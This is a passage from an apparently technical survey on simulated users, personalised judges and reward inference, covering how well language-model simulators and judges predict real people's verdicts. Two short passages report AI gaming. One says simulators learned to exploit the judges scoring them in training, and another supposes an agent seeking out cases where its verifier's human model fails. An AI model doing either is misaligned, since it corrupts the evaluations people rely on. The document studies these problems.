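| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The simulated users' first two habits became more like those of real people, but their uncertainty rose past the human level, and they showed less emotion than before even though the prompt asked for frustration. Calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so the agent's results with simulated users became a worse predictor of its results with real people.

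This result came from one prompt and one model, and it is not universal. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups the simulator had represented worst. Still, both experiments suggest that changing one behavior can disturb others, so a developer needs human data to know whether prompting a simulator to sound more human has helped.

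### Why a better assistant can be a worse simulated user

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to assistant training, which favours thorough, well-organised replies and going along with the other person. Real users often type as little as they can, reveal what they want in pieces, and keep to their original purpose when the assistant suggests something else. To imitate them, a model has to suppress much of its training.

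In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks for the answer. A real person who needed help couldn't give it. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. In another test, the assistant offers to help with a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time and GPT-4o mini 89%. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation where the real user had.

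A simulated user that drops its own question because the assistant proposed another would be a poor verifier, since it could accept work the requester never wanted. More capable models are not consistently more or less realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while GPT-5.1 scored well above GPT-3.5.

Naous and colleagues built an alternative by training models to write the user's side of real chatbot conversations. Each training example gives the model a general description of what the person wanted and the conversation so far, and the model learns to predict the user's next message or end the conversation. They got better results when they started from a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. When they started from assistants, the larger one did worse than the smaller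 one, with a *perplexity* of 27.25 against 18.45. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

UserLM-8b, the larger model from Naous and colleagues, stayed in role 94% of the time. When it replaced GPT-4o as the user on 65 coding and maths problems, a GPT-4o assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, and they may be right, but nobody ran the same problems with people. UserLM-8b also revealed less of the necessary information than GPT-4o (76.7% against 84.7%) and was much more likely to add demands that were not in the original problem, such as avoiding certain built-in functions. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the assistant failed because its user was realistic or because its user left out or invented requirements.

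On τ-bench, UserLM-8b's index was only 62.0. All four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested had lower success rates than people, which the researchers attributed to trouble following complicated role-play instructions. Naous and colleagues suggest that models of users could also make more realistic judges. The τ-bench ratings give little support for this so far, because the specialised simulators scored between 61.6 and 72.8, while most general-purpose models scored between 70 and 78.

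### Purpose-built simulators

Later projects trained on much more data. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also blame helpfulness training, so they start from base models. They assembled 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, trained a separate expert for each of 23 simulation tasks, and combined the experts into one model, Osim-8B. On τ-bench, its reactions scored 93.2 for similarity to people's, close to the 93.5 that people score against each other. The score is based on counts of words of frustration, accusation and changed plans across all the customer's messages, so a simulator could match people's totals while complaining about different things. The researchers also found that simulators learned to exploit the language-model judges that scored them in training, and used automatic detectors to limit this.

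In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) add information about what users were thinking. They first train the simulator on a similarly large collection of conversations, then on 2,155 in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The simulator learns to write a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message. Finally, they reward it for reproducing, at suitable moments, 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as changing the requirements partway through or not answering a question.

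The most common of the 13 behaviours in those recorded conversations, at 40.7% of cases, was judging an answer by a standard the person had never stated. A language model did the labelling, and the sample doesn't represent all users, but this is direct evidence that people hold work to unwritten criteria. In some cases, only the person's recorded thoughts gave any sign of the criterion.

With MIMESIS-9B as the customer, calibration error on τ-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. MIMESIS-9B can still exaggerate a customer's traits, as it did with a retail customer described as a private person who doesn't like sharing information. The human participant playing this customer asked why the agent needed their name and ZIP code, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details straight away, whereas MIMESIS-9B kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

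More realistic simulated users can also miss errors. In another conversation, an assistant told an English learner that it had corrected missing commas, but its corrections didn't include them. The learner thanked it. MIMESIS also accepted the explanation, so it predicted the learner's response better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which all pointed out the inconsistency.

These gains are mostly in conversation. Phan and colleagues left the ratings out of their version of the User-Sim Index because they didn't have the human survey answers they needed. In their tests of predicting people's preferences and judgements, MIMESIS-9B scored 69.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.1, a difference within the margin of error. On conversation, MIMESIS-9B led by 75.1 to 57.4. The preference tests don't have a simulated customer grade an agent's work, but they suggest that learning to talk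 like a user helps much less with predicting a user's verdict.

### Two papers, one human success rate

Phan and colleagues report that an agent succeeds in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when one of three frontier models plays the customer, but in only 63.6% with real users. With every simulator in their comparison that had been trained for the role, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users, so these simulators removed about half of the gap or more.

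The comparison may not be fair. *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5 as the agent, while the 63.6% in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* came from people talking to GPT-5.2. The rest of the human data in *MIMESIS* also matches the earlier study's to within rounding, so Phan and colleagues probably reused its human success rate. If they did, the gap of about 20 points reflects both the effect of simulated customers and any improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. The earlier study used the same agent with people and simulators and found a gap of at most 14.2 points. That is the safer estimate, although its simulators were older.

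The same problem would affect the result for MIMESIS. If GPT-5.5 does better with real customers than GPT-5.2 did, a simulator with which it scores only about 63.6% is harder to deal with than real customers are. Frontier models simulate customers who are too easy to deal with. Trained simulators appear to correct this, but only a new study of people using the newer agent could show whether they correct it by the right amount.

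Phan and colleagues also tested whether training with a more realistic simulator produces a better agent. They trained a small agent, Qwen3-8B, with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS-9B as the user, then tested it in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5 with MIMESIS, and the agent did better with all nine users. The average reached 31.1 when a coaching model also turned the simulator's private thoughts and replies into notes on how the agent could have responded better. The agent had no access to the thoughts or notes during testing. These results show that the training carries over to unfamiliar simulators, but not whether people would prefer the resulting agent, since all nine test users were language models.

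### Role-players and real requesters

The people in both τ-bench studies were playing the role of customers. They had a written goal, no order of their own, and nothing to lose if the agent got it wrong. When they said the agent had succeeded, they meant it had done what the instructions seemed to ask for. In the notation from earlier, the researchers assigned them θ, whereas a real requester already has θ*. Someone who has lost a real refund might also be angrier than a participant pretending to have lost one.

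Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had followed the role and answered the survey thoughtfully. This removes careless participants, but it could also remove some of the confusion and inconsistency that real customers bring.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of people who brought their own coding and writing tasks to a chatbot, so the real users were not role-playing. A language model infers each person's goal from the log, and each of 24 simulators pursues the same goals in new conversations. Another model describes how each real and simulated user behaved, and software sorts the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers then compare how often real and simulated users fall into each cluster, using a divergence measure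 that is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The closest on writing was UserLM-8b, at 0.411, which had an advantage because its training data overlapped with these logs. Larger models were not reliably closer. For example, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model did better than its 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks. Combining simulators that behave differently produced a mixture closer to real users than either simulator alone. That would help a developer who wants a varied test population more than a verifier that has to stand in for one requester.

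So the gap in conversation isn't just a product of role-playing. We don't know whether the same is true of the gap in judgement, because the logs record what people typed but not how they rated the work. To find out, researchers would need to have people judge work they had requested for their own purposes, and have a simulated user judge the same work without seeing their verdicts.

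## Can a judge learn what one particular person would accept?

Simulated users learn mainly to talk like the requester, and they tend to rate the experience too generously. Developers fit a preference-learned judge directly to people's verdicts, without simulating a conversation, so it ought to grade more like a person does. But those verdicts usually come from many people, and a verifier has to match the judgment of one requester.

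### Fitting a judge to people's choices

The usual way to turn people's choices between two answers into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

If two answers have the same score, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

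Developers fit the scores by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, a language model adapted to output a single number computes r. Training adjusts the model to maximise the sum of ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

Suppose 100 people compare a brief summary with a detailed one, and 60 choose the brief one. If d is the brief summary's score minus the detailed one's, the log-likelihood is 60 ln σ(d) + 40 ln(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is 60 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.6. The fitted value of d is therefore ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

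### What pooling hides

A verifier that uses these scores will pick the brief summary every time, which is the wrong choice for 40% of people. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because a million people with the same split of tastes would still give the brief summary a lead of 0.41.

The score also can't show why the lead is small. Perhaps 60 people firmly want brevity and 40 firmly want detail, in which case it matters a lot which kind of person the verifier is working for. Or perhaps all 100 find the summaries about equally good and lean slightly towards the brief one, in which case either summary would do. Asking each person several times would separate the two cases, but a standard judge receives no information about who made each choice.

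Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the judge. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority a little and hurts low-income students a lot, but the training can't account for that difference because each choice records only which answer someone preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

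Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. The order of two answers can therefore depend on what else was in the training data. Suppose the data also includes a padded version of the detailed summary. The 60% who want brevity rank the summaries brief, detailed, padded, and the other 40% rank them detailed, padded, brief. The brief summary is preferred to each of the others by 60% of people. The detailed one is preferred to the brief one by 40% and to the padded one by 100%, for an average of 70%. The judge now scores the detailed summary higher, even though no one's preferences have changed.

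Their remedy is to have the judge learn a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tried it on data in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, without telling the judge which was which. The judge's distributions showed where the two aims conflicted. A verifier could use this method to detect disagreement about a piece of work, but not to identify which side its requester was on. A distribution can also be wide because people choose inconsistently, which counts in the theory as another kind of hidden context.

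It is hard to say how much people's tastes differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the pooled ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, but 0.43 with Elo ratings. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise from ranking many models on one person's votes.

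### Describing the person to the judge

The simplest way to tailor a judge to one person is persona conditioning, which means giving the judge a profile of that person. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave early evidence that such judges are often wrong. They showed four language models a person's profile and two answers to a question, and asked which answer that person would prefer. GPT-4, the best of the four, was right 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

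Even that average is inflated by a set of Reddit posts in which one answer directly reflects something in the profile and the other doesn't. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on those posts, but 72.8% on PRISM (a collection of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries), 63.5% on American opinion surveys, and 59.1% on people's reactions to distressing news stories.

Dong and colleagues blame *persona sparsity*, meaning that the profile often lacks the facts needed to answer the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. In the lease example, the requester's age, job and religion wouldn't show whether they want their mother to know about the exit penalty.

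Another of their tests shows that a profile can add little. When they cut it down to the person's religion alone, GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM stayed at about 73%. One answer in each pair was often plainly better, so GPT-4 could pick it without knowing anything about the person. On the opinion surveys, the same cut lowered accuracy by between four and five points, to 58.8%, so the full profile helped only a little there.

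On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three human annotators given the same profiles was right 63.3% of the time, about the same as GPT-4's 62.3%. This suggests that what a profile contains limits accuracy more than how well the judge reads it.

### Letting the judge state its certainty

Dong and colleagues' remedy was to have the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and to trust only verdicts rated above 80. GPT-4 was confident about 480 of 3,015 survey answers and got 80.4% of them right, compared with 60.2% of the rest. On PRISM, it was right on 90.8% of 120 confident verdicts and 70.3% of the other 871. Confident verdicts were therefore more often right, but the judge is confident about only one case in seven or so, and a developer still has to decide what the verifier should do with the others.

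How well the method works also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey answers when it was confident, and Command R+ was confident about only two of them. Offering a "tie" option worked poorly because the models rarely chose it.

Newer models can still be confidently wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 multiple-choice legal questions where the right option could be missing. When no option was right, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Ignoring picks with confidence below 0.90 removed many of the errors, but finding a cut-off that works requires questions with known answers, which for a verifier would be verdicts from the requester. The exact figures may not carry over to tastes, which don't have right answers in the way legal questions do.

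A persona can also change a judge's stated confidence. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models judged relevance while simulating different personality traits. Low conscientiousness and high neuroticism each made them less overconfident, so a confidence cut-off that suits one persona may be wrong for another. An alternative to using the judge's reports is to measure its internal activity. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained a small probe to do this, and the probe's output was a better signal of when to abstain than the margin of the judge's verdict. But the probe also needs human verdicts for training.

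### Inferring a persona from past choices

If a ready-made profile says too little, a language model can write one from the person's earlier choices. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, do this with as few as 5 to 15 choices per person, in three steps:

1. The model sees a pair of answers, suggests why the person might prefer one of them, and predicts their choice. The system discards the reasoning whenever the prediction is wrong. It repeats this ten times with different subsets of the choices, and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts other choices it has held back.
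2. The model writes a persona based on the surviving reasons.
3. With the persona in view, the system searches for the past choices that are most useful as examples, again by testing them on the held-back choices.

The judge then receives the persona and the examples. Ryan and colleagues tested each part separately on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and compared the results with a Bradley-Terry judge fitted to everyone's choices. The table gives the percentage of choices each judge predicted correctly. Every judge used Llama 3.3 70B.

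| What the judge has | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Demographic profile | not available | 53.9 |
| Inferred persona | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Examples of past choices | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Inferred persona and examples | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| The same training, plus inferred personas | 72.2 | 64.0 |

The examples account for the whole gain. Giving the judge only the persona worked no better than telling it nothing, and adding the persona to the examples didn't help. One reason may be that most of what the personas contain could apply to almost anyone. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues used another model to check whether each persona matched its owner's statement. The model classified 56.1% of the personas as matches, but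 it also did so for 46% to 47% when they paired each persona with a random person's statement.

The judge trained on pooled choices did best, even though it had no information about the individual. The comparison somewhat favours it, because it had thousands of training examples from the same two sources. Ryan and colleagues also kept only the pairs on which five untrained judges disagreed, which makes untrained judges look worse. Still, adding personas to the pooled judge improved it by less than the margin of error.

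Stronger models didn't clearly benefit more from the persona and examples. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.4% on Chatbot Arena and rose from 56.5% to 57.8% on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the model on the public Chatbot Arena data, which would have already tuned it to those users. With Llama 3.3 70B, each additional choice per person raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by about 0.8 points.

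### Learning from the person's own verdicts

For *PERSONAJUDGE*, which replaces the persona with the person's own past verdicts, He and colleagues collected 4,200 judgments from 32 professional annotators. The annotators compared two chatbot replies, choosing the more helpful one in one task and the more harmless one in the other. They could also answer "neutral", which many preference datasets don't allow.

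The researchers also used software to log each annotator's clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards, they played each session back to the annotator and recorded the annotator's spoken explanation of their reasoning. A verdict took about a minute and an explanation about five minutes.

The judge saw up to eight examples from one annotator and then predicted that person's verdicts on 60 other pairs of replies. It first decided whether the person would have a preference and, if so, then predicted which reply they would prefer. He et al. tested four models, four numbers of examples and four combinations of data, giving 64 settings for each task. The table shows the percentage of verdicts predicted correctly. Except in the last row, the figures for judges are averages over models and, where examples were given, over the number of examples.

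| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Judge with no examples | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Always guessing the person's most common verdict | 49.9 | 46.8 |
| Judge with verdicts | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Judge with verdicts and interface logs | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Judge with verdicts, logs and explanations | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Judge with verdicts and explanations | 50.5 | 53.7 |
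| Recommended setting: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight verdicts with explanations | 58.1 | 55.8 |

Explanations helped the judge, while interface logs made it worse. He and colleagues suggest that an explanation puts the person's criteria into words that a language model can use, whereas the same pause or scroll can mean different things for different people. This is inconvenient for developers, since logs take no effort to collect and explanations take the most.

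Averaged over all the settings, the judge was right 48.0% of the time on harmlessness and 51.0% on helpfulness. Neither figure is significantly better than always guessing the person's most common verdict. The recommended setting beat that guess by eight or nine points, but some of its lead may be luck, because the researchers chose it based on the same results. After they corrected for testing 64 settings, three settings were still significantly better than a judge with no examples on harmlessness, and none were on helpfulness.

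Part of the problem is that the judges rarely chose the neutral verdict. Annotators chose it 43.9% of the time on harmlessness and 31.1% on helpfulness. Without examples, none of the judges chose it more than 4% of the time, and with examples they still chose it only 10% to 20% of the time. The study's design may have contributed, because in the first round the judge saw equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples wherever possible, which hid how often the person was neutral. The simple guess relies on that frequency. A judge that also had a tally of the person's past verdicts might do better, but the study didn't test one.

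A judge can overestimate what a person would accept. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), a language model predicted which recommendations a particular user would play. Without further training, it predicted far too many plays because it had no information about how rarely people take up a suggestion. A verifier with this fault would pass work that its requester would reject.

The judge did learn something about the individual from the examples. When He and colleagues replaced a person's examples with someone else's, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the difference was negligible with one example. Overall, it was largest with four or eight examples.

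Verdicts that differed from the majority of the three people who had judged the same pair made up 20.2% of verdicts on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. A judge that always predicts the consensus would get all of these wrong. *PERSONAJUDGE* got 36.7% and 36.0% of them right, only slightly more than the 33.3% expected from guessing at random among three verdicts. Swapping the examples gives better evidence that the judge picked up personal tastes.

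Accuracy also varied widely between people, from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. It was lowest for people who often disagreed with the other annotators and, on helpfulness, for those who were often neutral. People with unusual tastes are the hardest to model, even though they have the most to gain from a judge of their own because a consensus judge serves them worst.

He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so nobody knows how high these scores could go. 58% would be close to the ceiling if people would reverse a third of their own verdicts a month later, but far below it if they would reverse hardly any.

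### Newer models and real requesters

The four models in *PERSONAJUDGE* were all more than a year old when the study appeared in July 2026. Newer models might make better use of the same examples, but the 2026 tests of personalised judges only partly show whether they do.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,830 questions from different people. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the person's own criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The best score in any subject area was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. The judges had no information about the person, so the score shows how well they can do with general good sense alone. It may overstate this ability, because human raters also found the answers that avoided the criteria somewhat less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6 out of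 5, against 4.9 to 5.0).

Giving the judges a record of the person's past questions made them less accurate. Having a separate model first turn the record into a list of likely criteria restored their accuracy and often improved it slightly. When the judges had the person's actual criteria, they were almost always right, so working out a person's criteria is harder than applying them. The actual criteria came with the dataset, though, and the people themselves never chose between the two answers.

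Irrelevant details may explain why the raw record did harm. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes an assistant with a stored note that its user enjoys lively gatherings at home. When the user asked for help with a moody cat, the note made words such as "reunion" much more likely to appear in the reply. A judge might also give credit for irrelevant details, although the study tested only assistants.

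Other recent work gives little evidence about the strongest models. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a small judge with a persona chose correctly between texts 49.9% of the time in a test of personal writing style, no better than chance. Scoring models trained for each user did help pick better texts in the same paper. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) trains personalised judges with only about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and its benchmarks use artificial preferences instead of real people's choices.

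The largest test with real people studied assistants rather than judges, but it helps show whether individual data add anything to pooled data. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had rated chatbot answers. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's ratings, and another had also learned a representation of that participant's own tastes. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the individual version was only marginally better than the pooled one.

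This seems to conflict with the pooling example, in which 40% of people get the wrong summary. Kirk and colleagues' explanation is that people with similar tastes often ask similar questions, so a model trained on pooled data can learn which style suits which request without knowing who is asking. The participants' tastes may also have changed in two years, which would make the individual version look less useful than it could be.

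Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using their profile. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but on individual judgments it agreed with participants far less than they agreed with themselves.

None of these tests had people judge work they needed themselves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with interviews of 21 computer scientists who brought their own research questions to a tool that writes personalised literature reports. The tool inferred a profile from papers each person had picked, proposed ways to tailor the report, and then wrote it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints included profiles that overstated their expertise, proposals that were too narrow and reports that were too vague.

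The researchers then asked four language models to predict which outputs had satisfied each person. The models had the same material as the participants, along with a definition of the possible fault and six worked examples. For every output that someone disliked, the test included two that the same person liked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. No model did significantly better than that, and changing the number of examples made little difference. Balepur and colleagues think that a judge trained on many more of these verdicts might succeed, but an individual requester would have to supply them.

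## If the requester model is slightly wrong, how wrong is the inferred intent?

Personalised judges still get many of their requesters' verdicts wrong. If developers improved them until they were nearly right, would the inferred intent be nearly right too? Researchers have studied this question in inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The robot needs a *human model*, an assumption about how people with a given reward function behave. In the notation from earlier, this is the factor p(s | θ, context).

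Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two theorems about how errors in a human model affect the inferred reward, one alarming and one reassuring. In both, the robot picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded behaviour most probable under its human model. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between those parameters and the true ones, θ*. The error in the human model is its *KL divergence* from the person, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's and is zero when they match. If someone picks a brief summary 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is about 0.02.

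### A nearly perfect model can still fail

Theorem 2 applies to any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded actions. However small a divergence we allow between the model and the person, there is some possible person who stays within that limit in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the robot's inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value. Each recorded action is also the one this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to the robot having seen unusual behavior.

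In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. This person's θ is near 0, but they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny strip of numbers near 1. The robot sees one choice, from that strip, and infers that θ is near 1.

The divergence stays small because the strip is so narrow. If the divergence is 0.01, the person chooses from the strip about once in 2,000 times. Each number in the strip is more likely than any number outside it, but a record whose only choice is from the strip is still very unusual.

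Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because the proof starts with the recorded actions and then invents a person whose quirk affects exactly those actions. Normally the person comes first, and the record is a fair sample of what they do. But an agent trained against a verifier might seek out the cases where the verifier's model of the person fails.

### When small errors stay small

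Theorem 3 gives the reassuring result:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The expectation is over the records the person might produce. The divergence averages over the situations the person actually meets, given their true reward function. The theorem needs two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the record identifies a single θ*, so a robot with a perfect human model would recover it. The second is *strong log-concavity*. For any action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve can rise to a peak and then fall, but it can't rise again. A large c means that behaviour changes sharply with θ, so it reveals a lot about what the person wants. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the person and the robot's model of them.

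With plenty of data, the bound follows from comparing how well three models fit the person's behaviour: the model at the true θ*, the same model at its best-fitting θ, and a perfect model. The fit at θ* is worse than the perfect model's by exactly the divergence. Because the curve bends, it is also worse than the model's best fit by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ* and the best-fitting θ. No fit can beat the perfect model's, so this second loss can't exceed the divergence, and rearranging that inequality gives the theorem.

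The error bound depends heavily on c. With a divergence of 0.02 and c = 1, the bound on the squared error is 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. With the same divergence and c = 0.1, the limit on the typical error rises to about 0.63, which is nearly useless as a limit if θ ranges from 0 to 1. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the limit on the typical error by only about 30%.

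Hong and colleagues then looked for sudden failures in practice. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping on a grid, cared too little about later rewards, or were still learning a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded 10 real people playing that game, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they reached the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and treated the program as the true human. The robot's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as they moved its human model from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

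This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number in each experiment, and its model of the human improved by moving straight towards the right answer. Real requester models may not improve so smoothly. For example, one prompt made simulated customers less polite but also less emotional.

### Disagreement over what counts as close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that the reassuring theorem measures the wrong thing, because two reward functions can have nearly the same parameters and still rank all plans in opposite orders. For example, one might slightly favour brief summaries and the other slightly favour detailed ones. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all plans the same way, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

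By this measure, no human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a good inference if it is even slightly wrong. If a person picks the brief summary 51% of the time and the model estimates 49%, the behaviour is almost the same but the inferred preference is reversed. That mistake does little harm if the person barely cares, but people can also choose inconsistently when the choice matters to them. Excluding reward functions that are close to zero doesn't restore the guarantee.

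Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the *discount factor*, which is how much a person values a reward one step later compared with one now. Suppose the robot assumes a factor of 0.9. If we add 900 points to the first step of a plan and subtract 1,000 from the second, the changes cancel out because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the robot can't distinguish the original reward function from the altered one. But if the person's factor is 0.89, the altered version makes that plan worth 10 points more, and that could change which plan is best. Larger changes to the rewards can make even a tiny error in the discount factor matter. Some other errors, such as misjudging how noisily the person chooses, are harmless by this measure.

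The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the record identifies a single reward function, whereas the discounting example relies on several that explain the record equally well. Skalse and Abate consider this ambiguity normal in real applications. But their results describe the worst case, so one troublesome pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee, even if most pairs cause no problems. They suggest that excluding implausible reward functions might help, provided this doesn't also exclude the true one.

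### What the requester never said

Theorem 3 is least helpful for unstated requirements. Suppose one part of θ is how much the requester cares about exit penalties, and nothing they have written, accepted or rejected depended on it. The curve is then flat in that direction, so c is zero and there is no bound. The lava example has the same problem. If the penalty had affected one past request in 200, the record would contain some evidence, but the curve would bend very little on average, so the bound would be very loose.

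The probability of omitting a requirement might also not be log-concave in θ. People who don't care about a requirement leave it out, but so do people who think it is too obvious to mention. Those who care a moderate amount may be the most likely to write it down. The probability of an omission would then fall and rise again as θ increases, which log-concavity rules out. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple grid, where moving up was the best action for low and high values of θ but not for those in between. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

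A language model has another source of evidence, since it has learned what people usually want. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, using 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt left out half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about bad weather.

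An exit penalty is one of those circumstances, since it matters only if the lease has one. The models in this test are old, and the newest of the three did best, so current models probably guess more of the requirements. The test also measured whether models met the requirements in their own work, and a verifier might notice a missing warning more easily than it would think to include one. Still, the difference suggests that general knowledge helps most with what nearly everyone wants.

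### Reading meaning into an omission

A verifier also has to decide whether the requester meant an omission to communicate something. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this choice for robots. A *literal* person acts to get what they want, while a *pedagogic* person acts to teach the robot what they want. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching. Both robots infer a hidden goal, so a literal robot is not equivalent to a verifier that checks work against the written specification.

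In their example, people may always walk on the pavement, but the robot doesn't know whether they may also walk on the grass. If they may, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot is 50% sure that grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers its estimate to one in three. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it rules out grass completely, which is a serious mistake if the person wasn't trying to teach it anything.

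Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person H and a robot R share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- R1 is the best response to H1, so it does at least as well with H1 as R0 does.
- H1 adapts to R0, and by assumption this never makes the result worse than H0's behaviour would.
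- R0 is the best response to H0, so it does at least as well with H0 as R1 does.

A robot that reads too much into a literal person therefore never does better than one that reads too little into a pedagogic person. This makes the literal robot safer when the worst case matters most, but not always better on average. Suppose the four payoffs, in the order above, are 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. Compared with the literal robot, the pedagogic robot gains 0.4 with a pedagogic person and loses 0.05 with a literal one, so it does better on average if more than about 11% of people are pedagogic.

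Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants moved across a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots had to work out which colours were safe, out of eight possible combinations.

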